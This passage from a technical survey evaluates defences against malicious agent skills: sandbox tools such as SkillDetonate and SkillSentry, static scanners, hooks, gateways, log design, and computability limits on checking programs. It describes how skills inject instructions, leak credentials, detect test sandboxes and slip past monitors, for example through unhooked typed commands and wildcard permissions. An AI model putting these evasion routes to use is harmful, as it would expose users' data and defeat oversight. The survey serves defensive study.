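Suppose the team keeps its publishing key in a sensitive file, and SkillDetonate tests version 5 of the release-notes skill, which publishes the notes. The script opens the file, receives `#data1`, puts it in the login header and sends it to the team's website. SkillDetonate reports this normal login as a leak unless someone has put the site on the trusted list. Even then, it still reports a leak if the same script uses a thief's address instead. The tester would also have to permit writing to the project folder, where the skill saves its draft.

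The website would reject `#data1` as a login, so the run would end there without revealing what the skill does after a successful login.

### What it caught

The first test used SkillJect, a benchmark of harmless and malicious skills. Ji and colleagues ran each skill in its original form and in two disguised forms, one of them "packed", which means that the skill's real instructions appear only when it runs. They then switched off one part of SkillDetonate at a time:

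| Version of SkillDetonate | Malicious skills detected | Packed malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without following new instructions | 74.7% | 30.0% | 0.7% |
| Without taint tracking | 95.8% | 96.0% | 16.0% |

The detector catches packed skills by following new instructions. Taint tracking adds almost nothing to recall, but without it the detector can't distinguish a skill that reads a sensitive file and separately contacts a server from one that sends the file to that server.

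The same agent and model caught 56% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones when simply asked whether each skill was malicious. So the model's own judgement can't explain most of SkillDetonate's result.

The 2% false-alarm rate is less reliable than the 97% figure. It comes from three false alarms on 150 harmless skills, which are three versions each of only 50 originals. Cisco's scanner also flagged only 2% of the originals. Because it wrongly flags a far larger share of harmless skills elsewhere, these 50 were probably easy to recognize as harmless.

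For the second test, the researchers took 703 real malicious skills and kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate detected 87% of these. They consider this a lower bound because they excluded the other 81 for engineering reasons. For a marketplace, which would have to deal with those skills too, it looks more like an upper bound. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its recall would be about 77%.

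Cisco's scanner had higher recall than SkillDetonate on the unmodified real skills, at 99%. On disguised versions of the same skills, its recall fell to about 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed between 84% and 91%. The case for running skills therefore depends on attackers adapting to scanners. If they don't, a static scanner may catch just as many malicious skills.

### Why a harmful skill can pass

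Ji and colleagues examined every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed. In most cases the agent had read the harmful instruction but not acted on it, so there was nothing to record. Other skills needed a live server, an access key or an account that the sandbox didn't have. The few remaining skills ran past the 900-second limit.

The most common cause is incomplete path coverage, meaning that the test exercises only some of the skill's possible courses of action. A skill's branches depend not only on conditions in code, as an ordinary program's do, but also on whether the model follows a written instruction. A careful model is therefore a poor choice for testing, because it may decline a harmful step that a user's less careful agent would carry out, leaving a clean test record. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent, for use only in sandboxes, that follows every instruction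 it meets.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, show that a single run covers little of what a skill can do. They tried to run 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, without first selecting suspicious ones, and ran all but three. Judging by their files, half of the skills could run shell commands, but the sandbox recorded a shell command for 518, about one in twelve of all the skills run. They also found a family of skills containing a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration. No other file in these skills mentions the script, so the sandbox agent never ran it.

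Even the 518 may be too many, because an agent also runs commands that the skill didn't prompt. Pandey and colleagues repeated some tests without the skill, and the agent still ran shell commands in every run. Without such a comparison, a sandbox record shows what happened while the skill was loaded, but not which actions the skill caused.

*SkillSentry* addresses both problems. It first works out from the skill's description what the skill needs to do, and then searches the files for behaviour that might go further. For each suspicion it designs a test and adds whatever the behaviour seems to be waiting for, such as a decoy file or an imitation service. It then runs the same task four times:

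| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment | What the agent does anyway | What the skill adds in normal use |
| Environment with the decoy | Whether the decoy alone changes anything | What the skill does when it finds the decoy |

The system reports a skill as unsafe only if a harmful effect occurred, appeared only with the skill, is explained by the skill's files and goes beyond the advertised task. If a test never reaches the suspected behaviour, the result is "unresolved". This label seems right and worth adopting in other detectors, because most of them would label the same skill safe.

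On two benchmarks, the full method caught about 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% and 4% of the harmless ones. When the researchers ran the skills on general tasks instead of using the files to guide the tests, it caught only 4% and 8% of the malicious skills. Without the comparison runs, the average false-positive rate rose from 3% to 10%. But the system creates no decoy for a trigger it overlooks while reading the files, so the weaknesses of static analysis carry over to the choice of tests.

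SkillDetonate caught far more than 8% without planned decoys, and some of the skills it was tested on came from one of the same benchmarks. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two systems count different things, and SkillDetonate needs only a forbidden data flow or write to count a detection. A recall figure for "sandbox testing" in general would therefore mean very little.

Some skills may also behave differently because they detect the test. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares this to ordinary malware, which often checks for signs of analysis and then crashes, stalls or imitates a harmless program. On this view, the evaluator is part of the environment the program responds to. More realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with varied requests make the test harder to detect, but they can't rule out detection, and formal proofs show that no test can clear every possible program.

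A skill that hides nothing can also pass if its harmful content doesn't exist yet. SkillDetonate lets the agent reach the real internet, but until AIR replaced the page behind the brand-landingpage skill, even a perfect sandbox would have found nothing harmful. The same is true of the release-notes skill's style guide.

### Combining a run with other evidence

A November 2026 study by Truong-Le and colleagues used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills to test how much a sandbox record adds to what a model can detect from a skill's files. Cisco's scanner in its default configuration caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With a small language model added, the scanner caught only 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones.

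Their own system runs each skill once, for up to 300 seconds, under stricter rules than SkillDetonate's. The sandbox agent, Claude Opus 4.8, may take only local and reversible steps. When a skill calls for a dangerous action, the agent skips it and records the request. Scoring gives full weight to actions observed in the sandbox, somewhat less to blocked actions traceable to a line in the skill, and less than half to the agent's vague remarks about possible danger. A group of language models then reads the evidence and gives a verdict.

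The researchers kept those models the same and varied what they received:

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Static findings alone (second row) made the models call so few skills malicious that they missed nearly two thirds of the malicious ones. Added to the sandbox record, the same findings helped the models catch five more. Static findings seem most useful here when a judge has other evidence to check them against.

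The gain from 0.70 to 0.85 may not come entirely from running the skills. The sandbox record includes Claude Opus 4.8's comments and its reasons for skipping a step, so the judges also saw the opinion of another capable model that had read the skill. A test in which Opus only read the files would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one. The study also didn't repeat any runs, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

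One of the five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup, which tells the user to install a tool with the vendor's own command and sends an access key to the service that the key is for. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and one finding in the report described the installation command as harmless. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100. The models had misread normal behaviour as malicious, even though the sandbox hadn't confirmed any malicious action.

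### From 98,380 skills to 157

How useful any of these detectors would be to a marketplace depends heavily on how many skills are malicious to begin with. The most careful count comes from the February 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, who narrowed their collection in four steps:

1. They searched all 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for code and a language model for the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
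2. They ran every candidate in a container with fake keys, three to five times with different requests, for at most 60 seconds.
3. In 762 cases the sandbox recorded a warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection to an undocumented address.
4. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the 605 skills rejected at the last step were legitimate tools for security testing, managing passwords or diagnosing faults. Only about one in five of the skills that showed both a suspicious pattern and a warning sign in the sandbox turned out to be malicious.

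The 0.16% share of malicious skills is a lower bound. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. In a sample of 413 candidates that the tests hadn't confirmed, they judged that 93.2% contained triggers the 60-second runs hadn't set off, and another 1.9% were attacks that need several sessions to unfold. If all the skills with untested triggers were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That is probably too high, since nobody has seen those skills do harm, but it shows how many cases a short test can leave undecided.

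Pandey and colleagues found a rate near the top of this range. Their system used scores from a language model to judge 206 of 6,309 skills (3.3%) malicious. The largest group of threats is hacking tools published openly as skills, and whether those belong in the count depends on marketplace policy. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, the system gave the same verdict only 84% of the time.

### How many alarms would be real

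Let π be the share of skills that are malicious, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

At the lower bound of 0.16%, 160 of 100,000 skills would be malicious and 99,840 harmless. This calculation assumes that Cisco's default scanner has 91% recall and a 55% false positive rate, as in the 140-skill study. It assumes that SkillDetonate has 87% recall, as on the real malicious skills, and a 2% false positive rate, as on the benchmark. It also assumes that these rates would hold across a whole marketplace, which no study has tested.

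| | Cisco's default scanner | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 0.91 × 160 ≈ 146 | 0.87 × 160 ≈ 139 |
| False alarms | 0.55 × 99,840 ≈ 54,912 | 0.02 × 99,840 ≈ 1,997 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.3% (1 in 377) | 6.5% (1 in 15) |

SkillDetonate finds slightly fewer malicious skills but raises about one twenty-seventh as many false alarms. Even so, 14 of every 15 skills it flags would be harmless. A marketplace that automatically removed every skill SkillDetonate flagged would remove about 2,000 harmless skills along with 139 malicious ones, so a person would still have to review each flagged skill.

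The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With Pandey and colleagues' share of 3.3% instead of 0.16%, about 60% of SkillDetonate's alarms would be real, as would 5% of the scanner's. SkillDetonate's 2% false-positive rate comes from 50 original skills, so the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 5%, only 2.7% of SkillDetonate's alarms would be real with the 0.16% share.

The scanner's rates are even less certain. For the same default configuration, *SkillSentry* reports false-positive rates of 13% on one benchmark and 30% on another. On the first benchmark, the scanner's recall was only 45%, and at those rates about 0.6% of its alarms would be real. If its false-positive rate were 2%, as it was on the harmless skills that Ji and colleagues used, it would do as well as SkillDetonate until attackers began to disguise their skills. So the ranking of the two tools is less certain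 than the conclusion that most alarms will be false when malicious skills are this rare.

### What a run costs

Ji and colleagues measured about 153 seconds per skill for SkillDetonate and about 21 for Cisco's scanner. The 21 seconds probably include some work by a language model, because they also list about 5,600 tokens per skill for the scanner. *SkillSentry* reports that the default scanner uses no model and takes less than four seconds. SkillSentry's own tests took between 52 and 119 seconds per skill, depending on the benchmark. On the slowest benchmark, they used nearly 190,000 input tokens per skill, compared with about 14,000 tokens for SkillDetonate.

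Checking 100,000 skills on a single machine would take SkillDetonate 177 days at 153 seconds each, compared with 24 days for the scanner at 21 seconds each. A marketplace could spread SkillDetonate's work over 100 machines and finish in under two days, but reviewers' time is scarcer than machine time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, SkillDetonate's 2,136 alarms would take about 356 hours to check and the scanner's 55,058 would take more than 9,000. On these assumptions, SkillDetonate would cost much less overall once reviewers' pay is included.

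In Pandey and colleagues' study, static analysis and the sandbox rarely flagged the same skills. Static analysis flagged 303 skills as threats and the sandbox flagged 44, with only 11 in common. Many of the 33 that only the sandbox flagged may be false alarms, because the sandbox reported just three kinds of threat and two of those have a record of false alarms. A marketplace that sandboxed only the skills a static scanner had already flagged, as in Chen and colleagues' layered plan, would save time but would never run those 33.

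Every new version also needs its own test, because a sandbox result applies only to the files that ran. The extra time hardly matters for a marketplace skill that changes once a month. But some agents in the online-shop test revised their skills 20 times in a single run, and testing each revision with SkillDetonate would add 51 minutes. Monitoring during real use may be more practical for skills that change this quickly.

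## Watching skills while agents do real work

A sandbox test requires someone to choose the task, invent the data and set a time limit. Live monitoring doesn't, because it observes E(S, u, ρ) for the user's actual skill, task and configuration. If the style guide's owner has changed the page, a monitor can record the new text. If the publishing key is real, the login succeeds and the record continues past the point where a run with a fake key would have stopped.

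The drawback is that a skill doing real work can also do real harm. An alert two seconds after an upload can record a leak but can't prevent it. Whether a monitor can intervene earlier depends on where it is placed.

### Four places to observe an agent

| Observation point | What it shows | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | Instructions after injection, fetched pages, tool results | What a script does beyond the text it prints | A gateway can hold text back, but a log can't |
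| Tool calls | Each command, file path or address that the model requests | Injected commands, and what happens inside a script | Yes, before the call runs |
| Processes and files | Every program that starts and every file it opens | The user's request, and what the data means | A sandbox can refuse access, but a recorder can't |
| Network traffic | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Damage on the computer itself, and usually the content, because of encryption | A firewall can refuse an address |

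Tool calls are the most convenient place to block an action. Claude Code supports this with hooks, which are commands or other checks that run automatically at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a PreToolUse hook receives each tool call before it runs and can deny it. A PostToolUse hook runs after the call finishes, so it cannot block the call.

The PreToolUse hook runs when the model loads a skill through a tool call, but not when a user types `/release-notes`, because that involves no tool call. Only a different hook, UserPromptExpansion, can catch the typed skill by name, so an organisation that sets up only PreToolUse would miss every skill that users start themselves. A hook can also reject the typed prompt outright, which also stops the skill's injected commands from running.

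For skills that agents rewrite, the FileChanged hook reports any change to a watched file, whatever program made it, but can't prevent the change. A skill's header can also define its own hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session.

### One run through all four

Suppose the user types `/release-notes` to start version 5 of the skill, in which the formatting script also publishes the notes. The four records would look roughly like this:

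| Step | Text sent to the model | Tool calls | Processes and files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code injects the recent changes | The list of changes | Nothing | `git` starts and reads the project's history | Nothing |
| The agent fetches the style guide | The text that the web tool returns | The page's address | A connection by the agent software | The site and the amount of data |
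| The agent saves the draft | The draft | The file's path and full text | A write to notes.md | Nothing new |
| The agent runs the script | "12 entries formatted" | The `python3` command | Python starts, reads notes.md and opens a connection | An upload to the team's website |

The agent software also exchanges encrypted messages with the model's provider throughout the run.

The upload is the most important event here, but it appears in neither the model's text nor the tool calls. The network record shows the destination, but only the process record shows that the script made the connection and not, say, the user's browser. None of the four sources shows the script taking the publishing key from the computer's settings, because the script already has those settings in memory and doesn't open a file to read them.

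Only the process record shows the `git log` command. An injected command makes system calls like any other program, whether or not the model has read the skill yet. Datadog Security Labs used injected commands to reproduce a credential theft in which the model refused only after the upload had happened. A kernel-level monitor could have recorded that upload.

### Connecting system calls to the user's request

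The kernel has no information about what the user asked for. The connection to the team's website was the purpose of the run if the user wanted the notes published, but a serious mistake if they wanted to read a draft first. The system call is identical in both cases, so no rule based only on that call can separate them.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call this the semantic gap. Their tool records system calls and also reads the agent's exchanges with the model, which it captures before encryption and after decryption. It uses three clues to connect the two:

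- The agent, or a program it started, made the system call.
- The call came shortly after a response from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- The call contains a file name, address or command from that response.

A second model then reads the combined record. In one test, a web page misled a coding agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. The tool slowed agents by only 2.9% on average. But the second model works in the background, so it may reach its verdict after the agent has already sent the file.

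The clues also fail if the effect comes much later. An agent might write a script that the computer's scheduler runs an hour afterwards, when the agent is no longer active. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving each prompt a number, much like a label in taint tracking. The number passes to the programs the agent starts, the files they write, and any program that later opens those files. A new prompt's number is linked to the old one but kept distinct, so separate tasks don't merge into one enormous chain.

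In version 2 of the release-notes skill, the agent saved a copy of the style guide. AgentLoupe would label that copy with the number of the prompt that led to it, so an investigator could trace a strange instruction in October back to a page fetched in July.

AgentLoupe traced both delayed attacks in its tests and slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Two attacks are too few to judge its accuracy, though, and Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

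### SkillGate: checking text on its way to the agent

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, describe a gateway that checks a skill's text before the agent receives it. It sits between the agent and its MCP servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data). It also intercepts a common command for installing skills. The check has three steps:

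1. SkillGate searches the text for 530 suspicious patterns. If none match, the skill passes.
2. If any match, it sends the surrounding passages to a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which rates the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and adds a confidence score.
3. By default, SkillGate blocks a skill rated malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It quarantines a suspicious one at 0.5 or above and only warns about it below that.

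The test set contained 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written by hand:

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Skills sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Model reads every skill in full | 80.4% | 1.8% | 1,650 |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |

SkillGate missed about 35 malicious skills. Fifteen matched no pattern, so they were never sent to the model, and the model failed to flag roughly 20 others. But SkillGate used 77% fewer tokens than reading everything and took 0.8 seconds per skill on average, a delay few users would notice during an installation.

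The false alarms came mostly from encoded text in documentation. The three runs produced 7, 24 and 20 of them, an average of 17, so the rate is not very stable. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the lower bound from Liu and colleagues, about one in ten SkillGate alarms would be real. The true share is probably lower, because the test assumes attackers don't know about SkillGate.

What the paper calls runtime detection is closer to a very late scan, because SkillGate doesn't observe what the agent does with the text. During installation it reads only a skill's Markdown files, so it wouldn't examine the formatting script. It would also miss the style guide if the agent fetched it with its built-in web tool, because that text doesn't pass through an MCP server.

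### SkillSonar: a guard that is itself a skill

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard that checks actions instead of text. SkillSonar is itself a skill, and it instructs the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's request, the loaded skills and the session so far. The agent carries out routine actions, narrows or justifies riskier ones, and asks the user before it touches sensitive data or outside accounts. If an action is clearly outside the task, the agent should drop it and look for a safer way to finish.

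The researchers used a program to improve the guard. The program edited the guard's text, tried each version on malicious skills and used the failures to guide the next edits. The collection has 206 cases, each pairing an ordinary task with a skill that had already led an agent to do harm. The researchers used 95 cases for training and kept 111 for testing. Of the test cases, 59 involved overstepping permissions or mishandling private data, two kinds of harm absent from the training cases.

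These results are for Claude Code with the model GLM-5. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent completed the user's original task despite the malicious skill.

| Protection | Successful attacks, familiar kinds | Successful attacks, new kinds | Task score, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.6% | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Safety paragraph in the system prompt | 41.4% | 48.9% | 0.78 / 0.81 |
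| Permission prompts | 12.2% | 7.3% | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| Permission prompts, with seven common commands pre-approved | 46.0% | 61.0% | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| SkillSonar | 10.4% | 11.5% | 0.78 / 0.72 |

SkillSonar clearly helps, but on the new kinds of harm, ordinary permission prompts did slightly better at the same task score. Pre-approving seven types of command removed almost all of the protection the prompts gave. One of the seven was "python3" followed by anything, the same wildcard as in the release-notes skill's header. The test doesn't show how much of the loss came from that entry.

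With GLM-5, SkillSonar used about 6% more tokens and did not change the score on harmless tasks. With GPT-5.4, it cut the attack success rate to between 2% and 3%, but the score on harmless tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Those harmless tasks involved no other skill, so the figures don't measure how often SkillSonar would interfere with a legitimate skill that needs to do something unusual.

SkillSonar's main weakness is that nothing forces agents to consult it. When the researchers left out the instruction to consult the guard before every task, agents often ignored it, and attacks succeeded in 40.0% of the familiar cases and 58.2% of the new ones. With the instruction, attackers who adapted to the guard over three rounds still succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% without it. On a separate benchmark, SkillSafetyBench, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 93.3% to 52.9%.

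A guard built on hooks doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation in this way. SkillGuard, for example, uses Claude Code's hooks to judge each tool call. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) compares several defences and reports that only its own method stopped every malicious skill without blocking any harmless ones. The live part of that test covered only harm from sending data out, so it didn't measure protection against other harms, such as deleting files.

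### Harm from several skills together

Suppose the team also uses a bug-report skill that copies the customer's name and error message into the description of each fix, so that programmers can find the original complaint. This is reasonable for an internal record. The release-notes skill reads the descriptions, and version 5 publishes them. Customers' names end up on a public website even though neither skill is malicious and each does what its author intended.

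A reviewer who checks each skill separately is unlikely to notice this. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) therefore proposes checking the whole set of installed skills. This takes much more work, since 50 skills form 1,225 pairs, before counting groups of three. The outcome also depends on the model. In the paper's tests, one Claude model issued a harmful chain of commands, another only carried out the download, and a third refused.

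Most pairs of skills are harmless, so a useful check has to establish whether data can pass from one skill to the other. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) tested two simpler methods, which match skills by risk labels or by the types of data they handle. Only 16.5% and 18.2% of the combinations they flagged were exploitable. The paper's method also checks whether the agent would see one skill's output and could pass it to the next.

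*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) defines attacks in which skills are deliberately altered to cause harm in combination. Each altered skill passes a scanner on its own, and restoring any one of them to its original form removes the harm.

Two skills can also interact across conversations, when one saves a file that the other opens days later. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes SkillRelayGuard, a defence that reminds the agent where a saved file came from when the agent reads it and adds an advisory review before the agent acts.

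To trace the leaked names, an investigator would need a record that links the customer's complaint to the change description, the description to notes.md, and notes.md to the upload, because separate logs for the two skills would show two normal runs.

### What a log needs to contain

After an incident, Datadog Security Labs wants a team to be able to establish what ran, what it accessed, where it connected and which credentials to replace. For a skill, the team also needs to know what the instructions said at that moment. Claude Code can send records of its activity to an organisation's own log system, but Anthropic's *Monitoring* shows that the default settings leave much of this out:

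| Evidence | What it establishes | In Claude Code's exported log |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the skill's files | Which version ran | The entry for a skill's use has no field for a hash, and it hides the names of custom skills by default |
| Instructions after injection | What the model read | Only if the organisation turns on recording of full model requests |
| Fetched content | What the style guide said that day | With full requests, or with a separate option for tool content |
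| Commands | What the agent ran | Only with tool details turned on, and without the actions inside scripts |
| Destinations | Where data went | Addresses in tool calls, with tool details turned on; a script's own connections need process or network records |

The export is off until someone configures it. All events from one user prompt share an identifier, so a single run is easy to follow. The organisation's own system has to connect several sessions, so the log alone won't reveal a harmful combination of skills. A hook could fill the gap in the first row by recording the hash of each skill file before the skill loads.

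Turning everything on is expensive because each model request contains the entire conversation so far. If every request adds k kilobytes, a log of n full requests takes up

k(1 + 2 + … + n) = k · n(n + 1)/2.

If each of 50 requests adds 10 kilobytes, the conversation grows to 500 kilobytes, but the log grows to 12,750 kilobytes, about 25 times as much, because each logged request repeats the conversation so far. By default, Claude Code cuts each logged request at 60 kilobytes, so every request after the sixth would be incomplete. An organisation can avoid this by having Claude Code write the requests to separate files.

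Privacy is the stronger objection to logging everything. Full requests can include passwords, customer data and the contents of private files, and each event includes the user's email address if they are signed in with a Claude account. A complete log would therefore be valuable to a thief, and it would also be a detailed record of what each employee does.

A sensible compromise is to log commands, destinations and hashes for every run, and to keep the full text of each skill and fetched page in an archive that few people can open. The text is worth keeping because a hash can show that a page changed but not what it said. The archive needs only one copy per hash, so a style guide that stays the same for 200 runs is stored once. Commands also need care because they sometimes contain passwords.

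How long to keep the records depends on how late incidents are discovered. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default. The brand-landingpage skill was still on GitHub three months after AIR described its experiment, and a user who first heard of it then would have had no transcript left to check.

Logs can also have gaps. According to Anthropic, if the log server is unreachable, by default the agent keeps working and the software drops the records without reporting an error. If the log shows no upload, the team should still compare it with the process and network records before concluding that no data left the computer.

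## What no inspection can prove

Even a complete log describes only the runs it recorded, and no inspection can guarantee how every skill will behave in all future runs. A reviewer who has a program's complete source code may still be unable to determine what the program will eventually do, for mathematical reasons. The effect of written instructions depends on the model that reads them, the other text in its context and the task. The release-notes skill contains a formatting script and a list of numbered steps, and a reviewer can hope for much stronger guarantees about the script than about the steps.

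### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a function `halts(program, input)` that always gives the right answer. Anyone could then write this:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass        # run forever
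    else:
        return          # stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own source code, it runs forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly everything a reviewer would like to know. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide it correctly for every program in a general-purpose language. A simple search can show whether the formatting script contains the word "requests", but whether the script ever contacts an outside server depends on its behaviour, so the theorem applies. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes refunds, where "this agent stays within its refund limit" is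 also a property of this kind.

### "Solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing"

No checker can always reach a correct verdict on whether a program is safe. It is also impossible to build a weaker checker that eventually approves every safe program and never approves an unsafe one, even if it may run forever on unsafe programs without answering. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short proof of this second result, using a construction from earlier work on containing AI. Suppose the forbidden action is deleting the user's files.

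1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program M and any input w. The puzzle is whether M stops when it runs on w.
3. Write a new program p that runs M on w internally and deletes the user's files only if M stops.
4. If M never stops, p never reaches the deletion, so p is safe. If M does stop, p is unsafe.
5. Run M on w, and at the same time run the checker on p. If M stops, the puzzle is solved. If M never stops, p is safe, so the checker eventually approves it, and that solves the puzzle as well.
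6. This method would solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

Nothing in p is hidden or fetched later, so a reviewer can read every line, and the program x that runs is exactly the one the scanner examined. The reviewer still may not know what x will do, even though the inspection–execution gap is closed.

### Which rules evidence can settle

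Pérez-Acle asks the same question about three kinds of rule. A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts one outside it. Equivalently, every program in the set has a finite certificate that a machine can check.

| Rule | Example from the release-notes skill | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
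| Prohibition: never do a certain thing | The script never deletes the user's files | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: the public output is the same whatever the secret is | The published notes don't depend on a customer's name | No | No |
| Response: every request eventually gets an answer | The script finishes for every draft | No | No |

If a program violates a prohibition, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and check. The puzzle argument rules out a system that provides a certificate of safety for every safe program.

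Confidentiality is harder because it compares two runs of the same program, one with the secret 0 and one with the secret 1. One of Pérez-Acle's programs publishes the secret only after solving a puzzle. It complies exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. Another program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it works on the puzzle first and publishes "0" only when it has the solution. If there is no solution, the second run never publishes anything and the outputs differ, which is a leak. But an observer can't tell a run that will never publish from one that is merely slow, so no procedure can confirm every leak either. (The observer in this model has no clock. With a different observer, the classification could change.)

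For similar reasons, inspection can't prove or disprove that every request will eventually get an answer. Answering today's request doesn't guarantee an answer to tomorrow's, and a request that has waited a week may still get one.

All these cases follow from one theorem. A category of programs defined by visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a finite record of events can establish that a program belongs to it, whatever the program does afterwards, and a machine can list the records that do so. For example, a finite record can show that a program has deleted a file, but not that it will never delete one.

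Pérez-Acle therefore suggests writing rules that require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because such rules are easier to certify. For the release-notes skill, "record the user's approval before publishing" is easier to check than "never publish unwanted notes," because the log of a run can show that the approval came first.

### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

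Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Pérez-Acle turns it into a program like this:

```text
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        delete the user's files
```

A reviewer can understand this program in a minute. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians had found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no ordinary test run would trigger the deletion. In a test that simulated up to a million steps, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and passed each time. The same test caught a program built on the false claim that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

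A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that this program is safe, and a counterexample would show that it is unsafe, but an attacker could switch to another unsolved problem. Even without an unsolved problem, any checker that never approves an unsafe program will fail to approve some safe one, and Pérez-Acle shows how to build one from the checker's own code. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. Because the checker never approves unsafe programs, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever. It is therefore safe, but the checker never approves it. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, each resulting program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

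### What a time limit changes

Real test runs end after a set time, so the question becomes whether a program does the forbidden thing within its first T steps. A tester can answer that by running the program for T steps. A marketplace would like a scanner that gets the same answer faster by reading the code, but Pérez-Acle proves that no such scanner can be correct for every program.

The proof uses a program that runs the scanner on its own code and then does the opposite of what the scanner predicts. If the verdict is "allowed", it does the forbidden thing, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives with time to spare is therefore wrong. A scanner that is always right must take so long on this program that the program has no time left to act. In a simple model of a computer, and ignoring small terms, the scanner's running time t on this program satisfies

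t ≥ T/c,

where the constant c depends on the scanner but not on T. Doubling the time limit therefore roughly doubles the minimum time the scanner needs.

Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight scanners, in simulations with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The scanner that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the name of the forbidden operation.

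A scanner can still be faster than a full run if it is sometimes wrong or leaves some cases undecided. An "unresolved" verdict, like the one in *SkillSentry*, is therefore a sensible result for a fast scanner.

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them, but this is of little practical help. A program that uses m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ different states, which for only 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker that is always right may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

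### What scanners and monitors can enforce

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early researcher of computer viruses, used a similar argument to show that no program can detect all viruses without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless, so the detector would be wrong either way. Antivirus software became useful anyway, because it only has to recognise enough of the viruses that people actually write.

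*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) works out which rules different kinds of protection can enforce. Its definition of static analysis is broader than usual and covers any check that always reaches a verdict before the program runs for real, including a sandbox test with a time limit. Such checks can enforce exactly the decidable rules, meaning those for which some procedure always gives the right answer. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable, but "the program eventually stops" isn't. A scanner can still be certain to block every endless program if it accepts some false alarms. For example, it can enforce the 100-step rule, which also rejects harmless programs that need 101 steps.

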